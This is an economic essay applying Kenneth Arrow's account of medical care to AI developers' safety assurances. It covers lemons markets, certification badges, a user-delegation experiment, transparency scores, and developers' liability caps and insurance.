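# Arrow's 1963 account of medical care applied to AI safety assurances

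## Arrow's 1963 account of medical care

Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) offers an economic explanation of why medicine follows rules that most trades do not. In the United States of the early 1960s, doctors hardly advertised, few hospitals were run for profit, the law barred anyone without a licence from practising, and doctors charged rich patients more than poor ones. Arrow traced virtually all of this to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether a treatment will work. Patients therefore struggle to judge what they buy, and insurers pay for treatment whose necessity they cannot observe. The paper founded health economics as a discipline and influenced work well outside it. Savedoff, in *Kenneth Arrow and the birth of health economics*, a retrospective for the World Health Organization forty years later, counted 771 citations, in fields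 including banking, law and space policy.

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and supply them to others, put other people in a similar position. A developer offers a safety assurance, which is a statement that a system, or the way the company builds and tests it, is acceptably safe, along with any evidence the company gives. Users, deployers (organisations that use the model in their own products or work), insurers and regulators rely on that statement. Sometimes an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer, tests the model or reviews the evidence. Arrow wrote about none of these parties, so applying his account to them is an inference, and each step of his argument must be tested separately.

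### An ideal market as the yardstick

According to Savedoff, the Ford Foundation invited Arrow as part of an effort to bring economists together with people working in health, education and welfare, and he had to learn how medical care worked before he could write about it. He already had a precise idea of what a perfect market would achieve from his earlier work with the economist Gérard Debreu.

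In the competitive model, every buyer and seller takes the going price as given, and supply equals demand at that price. Arrow states two theorems about this model. The first is that if such an equilibrium exists, and if everything that affects anyone's costs or well-being has a price, then no other allocation of resources would make all participants better off. Economists call this state Pareto optimal. The second is that society can reach any optimal state it prefers by redistributing purchasing power and leaving the rest to the market, provided that production shows no increasing returns to scale and some minor conditions hold. If the conditions of both theorems held, public policy could be limited to taxes and transfers.

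Medicine does not meet the requirement that everything relevant has a price. For example, someone who refuses immunisation endangers the neighbours but does not compensate them. Arrow is mainly concerned with risk, however. He compares medical care with a competitive market in which people can also insure against any event that might affect their welfare, though most of that insurance does not exist.

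In comparing medical care with the yardstick, Arrow counted the medical profession's customs and organisation as data, along with prices and quantities, because he wanted to explain them. Milton Friedman, by contrast, had argued that economists should judge a model solely by its predictions, and came close to treating prices and quantities as the only data worth having. Arrow's hypothesis is that when a market falls short of the optimum, society will to some extent recognise the gap, and institutions outside the market, such as government and professional ethics, will arise to bridge it.

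Arrow does not assume that anyone has to design these institutions for this purpose, or that they always succeed. Some obstruct competition and so create new losses. Savedoff calls the hypothesis a controversial conjecture. Arrow says little about how a society notices a missing market and compensates for it, so an institution's existence is weak evidence that it works.

### Two risks and the insurance that would cover them

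A person faces the risk of falling ill and, once ill, the risk that treatment fails or brings only a partial or late recovery. Arrow argues that people would like to insure against both.

The case for insuring medical bills is simple. Let W be a person's wealth, X the unpredictable cost of medical care, and m the average of X. Someone who dislikes risk would rather lose m for certain than face a gamble that costs m on average:

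U(W − m) > E[U(W − X)]

Here U measures the satisfaction that wealth brings, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. An insurer that charges m and pays all the bills makes this customer better off. The insurer takes on little risk, because the total of many independent risks is fairly predictable. Insurers have running costs, so real premiums exceed m, but the customer still gains if the excess is moderate. Arrow proves in an appendix that the best policies in that case include deductibles or shared costs. American insurance at the time covered only between a fifth and a quarter of medical spending.

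Insurance against failed treatment is a stranger idea, and it matters more for the rest of this report. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and has an even chance of producing a benefit worth $3,000 to the patient. The average benefit is $1,500, so the treatment is worth having. A cautious patient may still refuse it, because half the time it leaves the patient ill and $1,000 poorer. If the patient instead pays $2,000 when the treatment works and nothing when it doesn't, the payments cover the cost on average and the patient can't lose by trying it, so the treatment goes ahead.

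Arrow calls this benchmark ideal insurance. It covers the buyer if the service fails, so the buyer in effect pays according to results. The physician could bear the risk by accepting payment according to benefit, or insurers could pool it across many physicians or patients. Arrow observes that either way, patients would have no reason to worry that the physician knows more than they do.

Arrow argued in 1963 that nobody sells such insurance because results do not distinguish avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. Some patients die under excellent care, and others recover despite bad care. He explained further in an interview with the medical magazine Proto (2013). Insurance can transfer uncertainty about the cost of care, he said, but it cannot transfer uncertainty about quality in any simple way, because somebody would first have to establish that the quality was low. Malpractice suits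 attempt this in extreme cases, and Arrow was reluctant to see fewer of them even though he thought them crude and costly.

### What the buyer cannot know

When there is uncertainty, people will pay for information. Arrow points out that information is an unusual commodity because a buyer who knew enough to say what a piece of it was worth would already have it. Patients buy information from physicians in the form of skilled care. They cannot easily learn its value by trial and error, as a household that buys bread hundreds of times can learn which baker is good, because few people have the same severe illness often enough to compare surgeons.

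The physician knows much more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do. Arrow calls this "informational inequality". Later economists call it asymmetric information, meaning that one side of a transaction knows more than the other about its consequences. Arrow distinguishes knowing the consequences of a purchase from knowing how the product is made. Every manufacturer knows more than its customers about how it makes the product, and usually this doesn't matter. A driver who could not build a gearbox can still tell whether a car suits the journey to work. In medicine, the buyer knows less than the seller about what the purchase will do for the buyer.

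Arrow adds in a footnote that, at some point in the past, physicians may not have known much more than their patients. His economic argument requires only that both sides believe physicians know more and behave accordingly. An industry could therefore have all the institutions of expert trust even if its experts knew rather little.

Ten years after Arrow's paper, Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods of this kind, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. It added them to Phillip Nelson's 1970 distinction between goods that buyers can judge on inspection, such as clothes, and goods they can judge only after use, such as wine. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace two lines of research to Darby and Karni's paper that use the term differently. In one,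 buyers do not know which treatment or repair they need. In the other, they know what they want but would find it expensive to check whether they got it, even afterwards. A safety assurance fits the second meaning more obviously. A user whose AI system has caused no trouble for a year cannot tell from that alone whether the system was safe or they were lucky.

Sellers can exploit the gap in several ways, and what the buyer can verify determines which is profitable. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) works through these with the example of a garage. If the customer can see only whether the car runs again, and pays only if it does, the dishonest mechanic makes a small repair and bills for a large one, which is overcharging. If the customer also asks for the old parts back, the mechanic can't bill for work not done, so he does the large repair needlessly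 and earns the larger margin on it, which is overtreatment. Undertreatment occurs when a customer needs the large repair but gets the small one.

There is some evidence that patients' ignorance has effects of this sort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. One would expect this difference if surgeons took advantage of patients, but it doesn't prove that they did, because physicians' families may be healthier or warier of surgery for other reasons.

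### Trust and delegation as substitutes

Patients who cannot make payment depend on results want at least a guarantee that the physician is using superior knowledge for their benefit. They cannot enforce this by watching the physician, because they would not know what to look for. A second opinion helps but costs money. Arrow argues that patients mostly rely on a general belief in the physician's ability and on the physician's social obligation to live up to it. That obligation is part of what patients pay for, though they can never inspect it thoroughly.

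Arrow's account explains much of the profession's unusual behaviour. Physicians are expected to give advice without regard to their own earnings, to treat according to need, and to certify illness truthfully even when the truth displeases the patient. They avoid appearing to seek profit because that would undermine patients' trust. Patients, in turn, let physicians decide on treatment, referral and hospital admission. The drawback is that a physician who saves a patient money by choosing something less than the standard "best" treatment risks being accused of letting the patient down, so the safe course is always to prescribe the best. Arrow similarly explains licensing as a response to the public's general uncertainty about quality. He mentions voluntary certification and doing nothing as alternatives, but does not work out which of the three would be best.

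Arrow argues more generally that when people can neither share information nor insure the risk, they coordinate through shared expectations, and clear signals help them do so. These signals impose conduct that efficiency does not strictly require. For example, physicians are expected not to advertise, although the logic of insurance does not require this.

Arrow supports this part of his account with observation and argument, but does not measure how far ethics restrains physicians. Later history suggests that the restraint depends on circumstances. Savedoff reports that trust in physicians' indifference to profit, and in the profession's ability to regulate itself, had eroded by the time he wrote. When Proto interviewed him, Arrow agreed that trust had eroded and mentioned newspaper advertisements for hospitals as a sign of it. He still thought that patients were relying on their doctors'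 sense of obligation not to do too much. He said that patients also rely on doctors to police one another, and that doctors "tend to stick together".

### Third-party payment

Insurance creates a separate problem called moral hazard, in which a party has less reason to avoid a cost because someone else bears it. Insurers would like to cover only events outside the customer's control, but in practice they never quite can. A householder with fire insurance may grow careless or, in the extreme case, commit arson. Arrow notes that the size of a medical bill depends not only on the illness but also on which doctor the patient chooses and how readily the patient uses medical services.

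An insurer or other third-party payer (someone other than the buyer and seller who bears the cost) cannot observe the consultation, so it relies on the physician to certify that a treatment is necessary. This makes the physician, in Arrow's words, "a controlling agent on behalf of the insurance companies". The check is weak because nobody controls the physician. It may be convenient for the physician, or pleasing to the patient, to order more expensive drugs, private nurses or more frequent visits, and the insurer pays. Arrow thought that other people saw enough of surgery and hospital stays to limit such extras there, which might be one reason insurance for them was more common. The physician had the most control under major medical insurance, where Arrow noted a marked rise in spending.

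Insurance also removes the patient's and the physician's reason to look for a better price, because the insurer will pay for the expensive hospital. Arrow concludes that "direct institutional control" therefore replaces market forces. He thought the incentive to hold down costs was strongest in prepayment plans, where one group supplies both the insurance and the care. In the Blue Cross plans, where insurer and hospital were separate, a conflict of interest had developed between them. By the time of Arrow's *Information, Responsibility, and Human Services* (1996), insurers and health maintenance organisations were routinely reviewing physicians' decisions. Arrow wrote that the job of economising had passed to the insurers, whose incentives "are not those of the patients".

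Later research supports the link between payment and treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a 1999 study by Jon Gruber, John Kim and Dina Mayzlin. It found that the frequency of caesarean deliveries responds to the difference between what insurance programmes pay for a caesarean and for a normal birth, even though this difference does not change a mother's medical need.

These problems would remain even if the patient had a medical degree. The insurer still could not see whether the treatment was needed, the physician would still certify that it was, and the patient would still have no reason to ask for the cheaper option. Popular summaries tend to leave out this half of the argument. Proto's introduction to its interview, for instance, goes straight from the consumer's uncertainty about quality to the need to trust physicians. Latsis and Repapis, in *From neoclassical theory to mainstream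 modelling*, a history of the idea of moral hazard, show that economists, by contrast, came to remember Arrow chiefly as a forerunner of formal models of moral hazard and asymmetric information, and forgot his discussion of trust and social norms.

Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks, or worse products, to fill a market when the other side cannot tell them from better ones. Arrow describes how a plan that charges healthy and sickly people the same premium can lose the healthy ones to a competitor with a lower price and be left with the expensive customers. He gives this less space than moral hazard. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, applied the idea to product quality and, as Latsis and Repapis note, remarked on Arrow's emphasis.

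### Objections and replies

Arrow claims that a combination of features sets medical care apart, though no single feature is unique to it, and his postscript says that all professions share some of them. Nintil's sceptical essay, *Kenneth Arrow on the welfare economics of medical care, a critical assessment*, points out that mechanics, butchers and consultants also know more than their customers, which Arrow had already conceded. It adds that anyone can now look up what a hip replacement involves. Nintil's own comparison ends up close to Arrow's, since it finds that only health care, of the goods it considers, is both critical to life and unpredictable in demand.

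Nintil reprints a reader's reply citing a survey of 2,996 Americans below retirement age. Most respondents strongly favoured shopping around for care, but 13 per cent had looked for price information and 3 per cent had compared prices before receiving care. The survey concerned prices, and quality is surely harder to compare.

The objection is stronger against the idea that unequal information alone explains medicine's institutions. Arrow acknowledged in 1996 that the same inequality exists between car makers and car buyers. Car buyers still make their own decisions, and product liability law holds the better-informed party responsible for the product. The same gap has therefore led to licensing and an ethical code in medicine and to liability in car manufacturing, while garage customers rely on asking for their old parts back. The response must depend on other facts, such as how much harm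 a mistake does and whether buyers get enough practice to learn.

D. S. Lees and R. G. Rice replied to Arrow in 1965 that buying and selling insurance costs money, so the absence of a policy may only mean that it would cost more than it is worth. They added that new insurance markets take time to appear, and that a permanent public institution is a poor response to a temporary gap. Arrow responded, in a passage Latsis and Repapis quote, that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield network was neither a competitive market nor a profit-maximising monopoly, but a voluntary association that had in effect acted as a government. That defends his account of how institutions arise, but it doesn't answer the objection about cost. The objection undermines his decision to treat the observed absence of a market as sufficient proof that a risk could not be marketed.

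Mises Wire's *Moral Hazard* takes a more radical view, based on the Austrian school of economics, which centres on entrepreneurs rather than equilibrium. In this view, no optimal quantity of medical care exists apart from the one entrepreneurs discover, so it is a mistake to compare real markets with an ideal one. Accepting this would remove Arrow's measure of what is lost, but would not affect his description of who knows what and who pays.

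Mark Pauly's criticism in 1968 was the most consequential. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes the exchange. Pauly argued that insured patients use more care for the same reason that people buy more of anything when its price falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a visit to the doctor costs $50 and is worth $20 to the patient. An uninsured patient would stay at home, but a fully insured patient goes, and the other policyholders bear nearly all of the cost. If enough people do this, the waste can exceed the value of the protection. Pauly concluded that some medical expenses "will not and should not be insured", even when everyone dislikes risk. He called the patients' response rational economic behaviour and denied that it showed any "moral perfidy".

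Arrow conceded Pauly's main point, writing that Pauly had "convincingly shown" that complete insurance is no longer optimal when it affects demand. By contrast, in the 1963 paper Arrow had called the welfare case for insurance of all sorts "overwhelming" and treated moral hazard as a practical limitation that did not alter that case.

Arrow did not accept that prices were the only way to ration care under insurance. In a list quoted by Latsis and Repapis, he says that the insurer can examine each item on the bill and refuse whatever is out of the ordinary, or it can rely on physicians' professional ethics or patients' willingness to follow accepted norms. Arrow also did not think that calling conduct rational settled whether it was right. In a passage that Mises Wire reproduces, he gives the example of Judas Iscariot, who also made a profit.

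Pauly was right about complete insurance, and Arrow was right to reply that norms can partly replace prices. How far they do so is an empirical question that neither man answered. Their exchange also shifted attention away from the physician's unsupervised power to certify, which had been central to the problem in 1963. Pauly's model focuses on the patient's response to a low price and gives less attention to the seller's part in running up the bill. Arrow's original version is more useful when the seller supplies the evidence that others rely on.

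The last dispute is about politics. Savedoff notes that people cite the paper both to show that markets can work in medicine and to defend institutions outside the market. When the economist Paul Krugman invoked it in 2009 during the debate over American health reform, Econlib (2009), a free-market economics site, published a reply objecting that the article contains no argument for a government role. Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has since argued at greater length on Econlib that fully applying Arrow's insights would mean less intervention. He cites passages in which Arrow says that licensing raises costs and that remedies can backfire.

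The text does not support the flat denial. Arrow writes that "the government should undertake insurance" where the market for it has failed to emerge. Cannon does not quote that sentence, and he reads Arrow as firmly opposed to subsidies for medical education, although the passage describes what genuinely competitive conditions would require. Supporters of intervention also read too much into the paper. Arrow says that he has been "chary about drawing policy inferences", and Nintil points out that his often-quoted remark that laissez-faire in medicine is intolerable describes what he took to be the social consensus about licensing. His one direct recommendation concerns missing insurance markets, and Pauly's argument weakened it five years later.

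In 2001 the economist James Robinson complained that people had seized on unequal information to justify "every inefficiency, idiosyncrasy, and interest-serving institution" in health care, as though whatever exists must serve a purpose. Cannon quotes this complaint in a shorter piece for Econlib, and it applies to any use of Arrow's paper, in medicine or outside it. Arrow's hypothesis makes that mistake easy, even though he warned that institutions which arise to fill a gap may fill it badly. Buyers' inability to judge quality explains why they might want a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a particular licence, professional code or published assurance gives them one.

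## Users choosing AI systems of unknown quality: a 2026 experiment

Arrow's argument begins with a buyer who cannot judge what is for sale. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) put users of AI in that position. They paid 330 people, recruited online, to make 30 yes-or-no judgements each. Ten were about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. In every round, participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems.

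The researchers simulated these systems. A good one gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one, which they call a "lemon", did so 15 per cent of the time. Based on earlier studies, they expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, which counted towards a cash bonus.

The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Each of the six resulting groups had 50 people. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the lemons, whose test results did not carry over to new cases. Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons and also saw a data-quality rating, which identified the one good system with certainty.

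Participants learned after each round whether the answer was right. New systems then replaced the old ones in the same proportions, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Participants who saw only names could still learn roughly how common lemons were, but they overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly with practice.

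| Lemons in the pool of ten | Decisions handed to AI (with and without scores) | Extra coins per ten rounds from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

People used AI less when lemons were common, but still too often. On the study's assumptions, choosing at random from a pool with six lemons earns 13.5 coins a round on average, against 16.5 for working alone. Choosing only among high scorers raises the average to 19.5. Seeing the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI, but it helped them avoid lemons when they did. The scores helped little in the nine-lemon pool, where three of the four high scorers were lemons.

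Participants who could identify the good system with certainty earned 91 coins more per ten rounds than those who saw only names. They still handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions, and earned about a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test them.

The experiment is good evidence that people learn slowly how many bad systems a market contains, because they did so even in conditions that favoured learning. A system that gets 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong does far worse than a coin toss, and feedback was immediate. The experiment is much weaker evidence about safety, because none of the simulated systems had a rare or delayed failure. The researchers acknowledge that users might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure. They also held prices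 and the share of bad systems fixed, so they could not observe whether good sellers leave the market.

### When safe sellers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained why sellers of good products might leave a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep their cars.

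The same reasoning applies if the hidden quality is safety. Suppose that a safe AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its developer 70 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Both are worth supplying. If 60 per cent of systems are unsafe, and buyers know this but cannot tell which ones, the most they will pay is the average value:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64

Safe developers cannot cover their costs at a price of 64, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only unsafe systems remain and pay at most 40. The unsafe developers still make a profit, and the buyers get systems worth what they pay. Society loses the safe systems, each of which was worth 30 more than it cost.

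This outcome depends on the share of systems that are unsafe and on what buyers believe that share to be. If at least half of the systems were safe, buyers would pay 70 or more and safe developers could stay. If buyers wrongly thought that only 40 per cent of systems were unsafe, they would pay up to 76, and safe developers would survive because of the mistake. Participants who underestimated the number of lemons made this kind of mistake.

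A market with many grades of quality can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of a car is its value to its owner, which is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times that amount. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth less than p to them. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of p. Buyers won't pay any price on these terms, so nobody sells a car, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

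### Badges, including those that sellers award themselves

A badge can keep safe developers in the market even if it is often wrong. If 90 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones receive it, then out of 100 systems, 36 of the 40 safe ones and 18 of the 60 unsafe ones carry the badge. Two-thirds of badged systems are safe, so a badged system is worth 80 to a buyer, and safe developers can charge enough to cover their costs. A third of the buyers who rely on the badge still get an unsafe system.

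Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives that a badge should increase a rational buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sellers receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. The market may still fail when that condition is met. In this example, if 70 per cent of unsafe systems had the badge, a badged system would be worth about 68, and safe developers would leave.

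If developers award the badge to themselves, unsafe developers have more to gain from it than safe ones. An unsafe developer makes at most 10 on each sale when buyers know its system is unsafe, but up to 50 by selling at the badged price of 80. A safe developer makes at most 10 at that price. Unless false badges are penalized, every developer will display one, buyers will learn nothing from it, and the price they will pay will fall back to 64. Buyers likewise learn nothing from a safety assurance that nobody outside the company can check, unless the law or concern for its reputation deters the developer from making a false one.

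Edelman's study of websites suggests that sites with a laxly awarded badge can be less trustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Edelman compared its members in January 2006 with about half a million popular sites, using automated tests for problems such as spam and spyware. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4 per cent failed, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. About 1 per cent of sites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, failed, but with only 287 of them in the sample, this advantage was not statistically significant.

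TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since the automated tests penalised some practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed. But a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct would still have been misled. Independent certification can be more informative than a seller's own badge, depending on how strictly the certifier checks.

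### Why honest disclosure may not be enough

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed a more hopeful argument about voluntary disclosure. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so to stand out. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until buyers can assume that any seller who stays silent is among the worst.

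This depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player had information that mattered to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, March 2026) describes a different problem, which arises even when everything a company discloses is true. In the paper's model, two AI companies each choose whether to sell a more or a less reliable product. The more reliable product costs more to develop and run, and it is slower. Its maker can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The more the maker spends on certification, the more users understand the certificate.

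Let v be the value to a user of fewer errors, ℓ the cost of the slower service, and λ the fraction of users who understand the certificate. Users who don't understand it see only that the product is slower. On average, therefore, users judge the reliable product to be better by

λv − ℓ

Yet everyone who uses it gains v − ℓ, including those who saw no reason to pay for it.

In the earlier example, a safe system is worth 60 more to its user than an unsafe one and costs 40 more to supply. Leaving speed aside, a company in this model gains by switching to the safe product only if 60λ is greater than 40, so more than two-thirds of users must understand the certificate. The fraction must be higher still to cover the costs of development and certification. If only a third understand it, both companies sell the unsafe product. Zhang and colleagues call such an outcome a "quality trap" when society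 would be better off with one company supplying the better product.

Zhang and colleagues offer no data on how many users understand AI safety documents, so their model shows how honest disclosure could fail but not how often it does. The model also assumes that users who cannot read a certificate learn nothing from it, though in practice they might ask an expert or copy a customer who can read it. If the assumption is roughly right, publishing more documents will do little unless more users can understand them. Legal liability does not depend on users' understanding, because it makes the unreliable product more expensive to sell.

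The model also implies that two companies with equally reliable products will not pay for certificates, because neither would win customers from the other. The lack of certificates could therefore mean that both products are safe or that both are unsafe.

AI companies' disclosures are broadly consistent with weak incentives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are hard to compare because the criteria and the list of companies changed, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to give. Most companies published test results on the risks of their models but said much less about their methods, often too little for an outsider to repeat the tests.

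Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the March 2026 model if business customers are better able to use what they read, but the ranking alone cannot establish that this is the reason for the high scores.

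### What users can learn for themselves

The main objection to applying this analysis to AI is that users try products, complain about them and switch. Akerlof counts brand names among the remedies for hidden quality because disappointed customers can buy less in future. Arrow likewise notes that buyers can, over time, check their trust in a particular seller against experience. Erlei and colleagues excluded this remedy by replacing the systems after every round. Real users mostly choose among a few well-known developers and may stay with one for months.

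The objection is right about ordinary faults. Arrow's patient has too few severe illnesses to learn from them, but someone who uses a chatbot several times a day has many chances to notice that it is slow, that its code doesn't run or that its summaries leave out the main point. Users can also learn from other people's reviews. Competition should therefore correct many of these faults.

When users cannot tell whether an answer was good, Arrow's condition about judging consequences holds, and repeated use helps much less. A program may work in every case its owner tries but fail in an unusual one, and bad medical advice can sound convincing to someone without training. Erlei and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Jan Biermann, John Horton and Johannes Walter, in which people struggled to verify the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them. The economics blog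 post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) points out that a free trial reveals little in such cases, and that makers of poor models can offer one too.

Arrow's remaining condition is that both sides believe the seller knows more. This can hold even if developers are unsure about their own systems. It seems likely for AI developers and their users, but none of these studies measured it. Participants who kept making their own decisions when they had a system they knew to be 90 per cent accurate were less deferential than Arrow's patients, but people can distrust a product and still believe its maker understands it better than they do.

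Rare failures are a harder case for reputation. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in every million requests. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see one failure. A million such users would together see about 20 failures a day, and news of these could spread quickly. Reputation can therefore reveal a danger that few users would discover on their own, provided the victims recognise the harm and can trace it to the system.

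Users often cannot learn from experience which AI developers are safe. If an AI system writes code with a security flaw and a thief exploits it a year later, the owner may never connect the two. Some victims are not users. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing letters has no complaint about the product, and the recipients may not know that AI was involved. Developers also replace their models often, so a good record may belong to a system that is no longer on sale. And if a single failure could be catastrophic, users cannot wait for one before deciding which developer to avoid.

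## Deployers' contracts with AI developers: who pays when a system fails

A deployer can ask for a promise of compensation if the system fails, which an individual user rarely gets. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) considers a retailer that loses money by relying on an AI application. The loss could fall on the retailer, the application's supplier or the developer of the underlying model. In July 2026 the taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published guidance on such cases in English law. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the guidance separates responsibilities that companies accept voluntarily, mainly in contracts, from liability that the law imposes, mainly for wrongs such as negligence.

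If Arrow's benchmark of ideal insurance applied to AI contracts, the developer or an insurer would bear the retailer's loss.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The standard business terms of two leading developers are far from that benchmark. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (as of late November 2026) and OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025) have much in common.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
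|---|---|---|
| Cap on the developer's liability | What the deployer paid in the past 12 months | What the deployer paid in the past 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities |
| Promise about quality | The service matches its documentation | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
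| Outsiders' claims that the deployer covers | Those related to its applications or content, or to use in breach of the agreement | Those related to its inputs, or to use in breach of Anthropic's rules |

OpenAI revised its agreement effective 1 January 2026, but the liability clauses appear unchanged. *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the same exclusion of indirect damages, and its machine-written summary gives the same 12-month cap. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reproduces the same exceptions. OpenAI's April 2026 version of the agreement for US federal buyers also includes the promise about documentation.

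Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees that its system is safe or accurate. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and leaves the deployer to judge whether the outputs suit its purpose. OpenAI makes a promise about documentation that Anthropic does not, but it does not promise to correct defects. If a published safety report counted as documentation, a false statement in it might breach OpenAI's agreement, though the cap would still limit the compensation.

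Both companies exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so a deployer may recover less than the cap. Anthropic's limits apply to negligence and product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which would matter if a developer knew that its safety assurance was false. If the assurance was honest but wrong, the deployer can usually recover at most a year's fees.

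Intellectual property is the main exception. Both companies will defend deployers, without a cap, against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's rights. This protection has exclusions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, a deployer loses the protection for outputs if it switched off a relevant safety feature. The same terms make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf. For trial or "beta" services, which have not had the same security audits, OpenAI's agreement excludes all liability.

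OpenAI's standard agreement also requires the deployer to cover OpenAI's costs when an outsider brings a claim related to the deployer's application, and the liability cap does not apply to this obligation. A deployer that pays $200,000 a year could therefore owe OpenAI millions, while OpenAI would owe it at most $200,000 for an ordinary failure. An injured outsider, who has signed no contract, can still sue OpenAI, but the deployer may have to cover the resulting costs.

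The federal version omits this obligation and lifts the cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. Special rules for government contracts may explain these changes better than bargaining power does. Smaller firms probably have to accept the standard terms. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports an early UK government finding that gaps in the law may expose business users to AI risks they don't fully understand. According to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that the law in England and Wales gives businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants. Neither finding measures how often small firms bear losses that a developer could have prevented.

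### How a cap weakens the incentive to test

Suppose that 100 deployers each pay a developer $200,000 a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of a failure that costs it $5 million. On average, two failures occur each year, costing the deployers $10 million in total. The developer could halve the chance of failure by running tests that cost $1 million a year.

The tests would prevent one failure a year on average, saving $5 million. Under ideal insurance, a developer that bore these losses would gain $4 million by testing. Under a cap of one year's fees, the developer would spend $1 million on tests to save at most $200,000 per failure. The cap would have to be five times the annual fee for the avoided liability alone to cover the cost of the tests. The developer may save even less than $200,000, because a deployer that accepted the system "as is" may recover nothing.

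The cap would matter less if deployers could check the developer's work. Each deployer gains $50,000 a year from the tests, and an equal share of the cost is $10,000. If deployers could verify that the developer had run effective tests, they would pay enough extra to cover the cost, whatever the liability terms. Deployers who cannot verify this must rely on the developer's safety assurance, and they have little recourse under the capped contract if the assurance is wrong.

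Concern for its reputation might still persuade the developer to test. For that to happen, each failure would have to cost it at least $800,000 in lost future profit, on top of the $200,000 in liability. If the developer earns $80,000 a year in profit from each deployer, it would have to lose ten deployers for a year after every failure. If deployers learned of only one failure in four, it would have to lose 40 for a year after each failure they learned of.

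A developer could plausibly lose customers on that scale after a notorious accident, but ordinary failure records are harder to interpret. If the failures are independent, a developer that skips the tests will still have no failures in about 13 per cent of years, while one that runs them will have two or more in about 26 per cent.

A developer could make its assurance more believable by offering to pay for the losses. To compensate deployers in full, a developer that tests its system would spend an average of $60,000 per deployer, including the cost of the tests, while one that doesn't test would spend $100,000. If both charged $75,000 for the guarantee, only the developer that tested would make money on it. The guarantee would therefore be more informative than a badge that developers award themselves, as long as the developer could afford to pay and the parties could agree on what caused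 the loss.

### Insurance that pays when AI underperforms

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover of this kind since 2018 and now offers it under the name aiSure. An AI vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and the insurer pays the compensation if the system falls short. In an example from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the payout for a missed one equals the loss. Companies can also insure AI that they use themselves, and a payout need not depend on anyone's legal liability.

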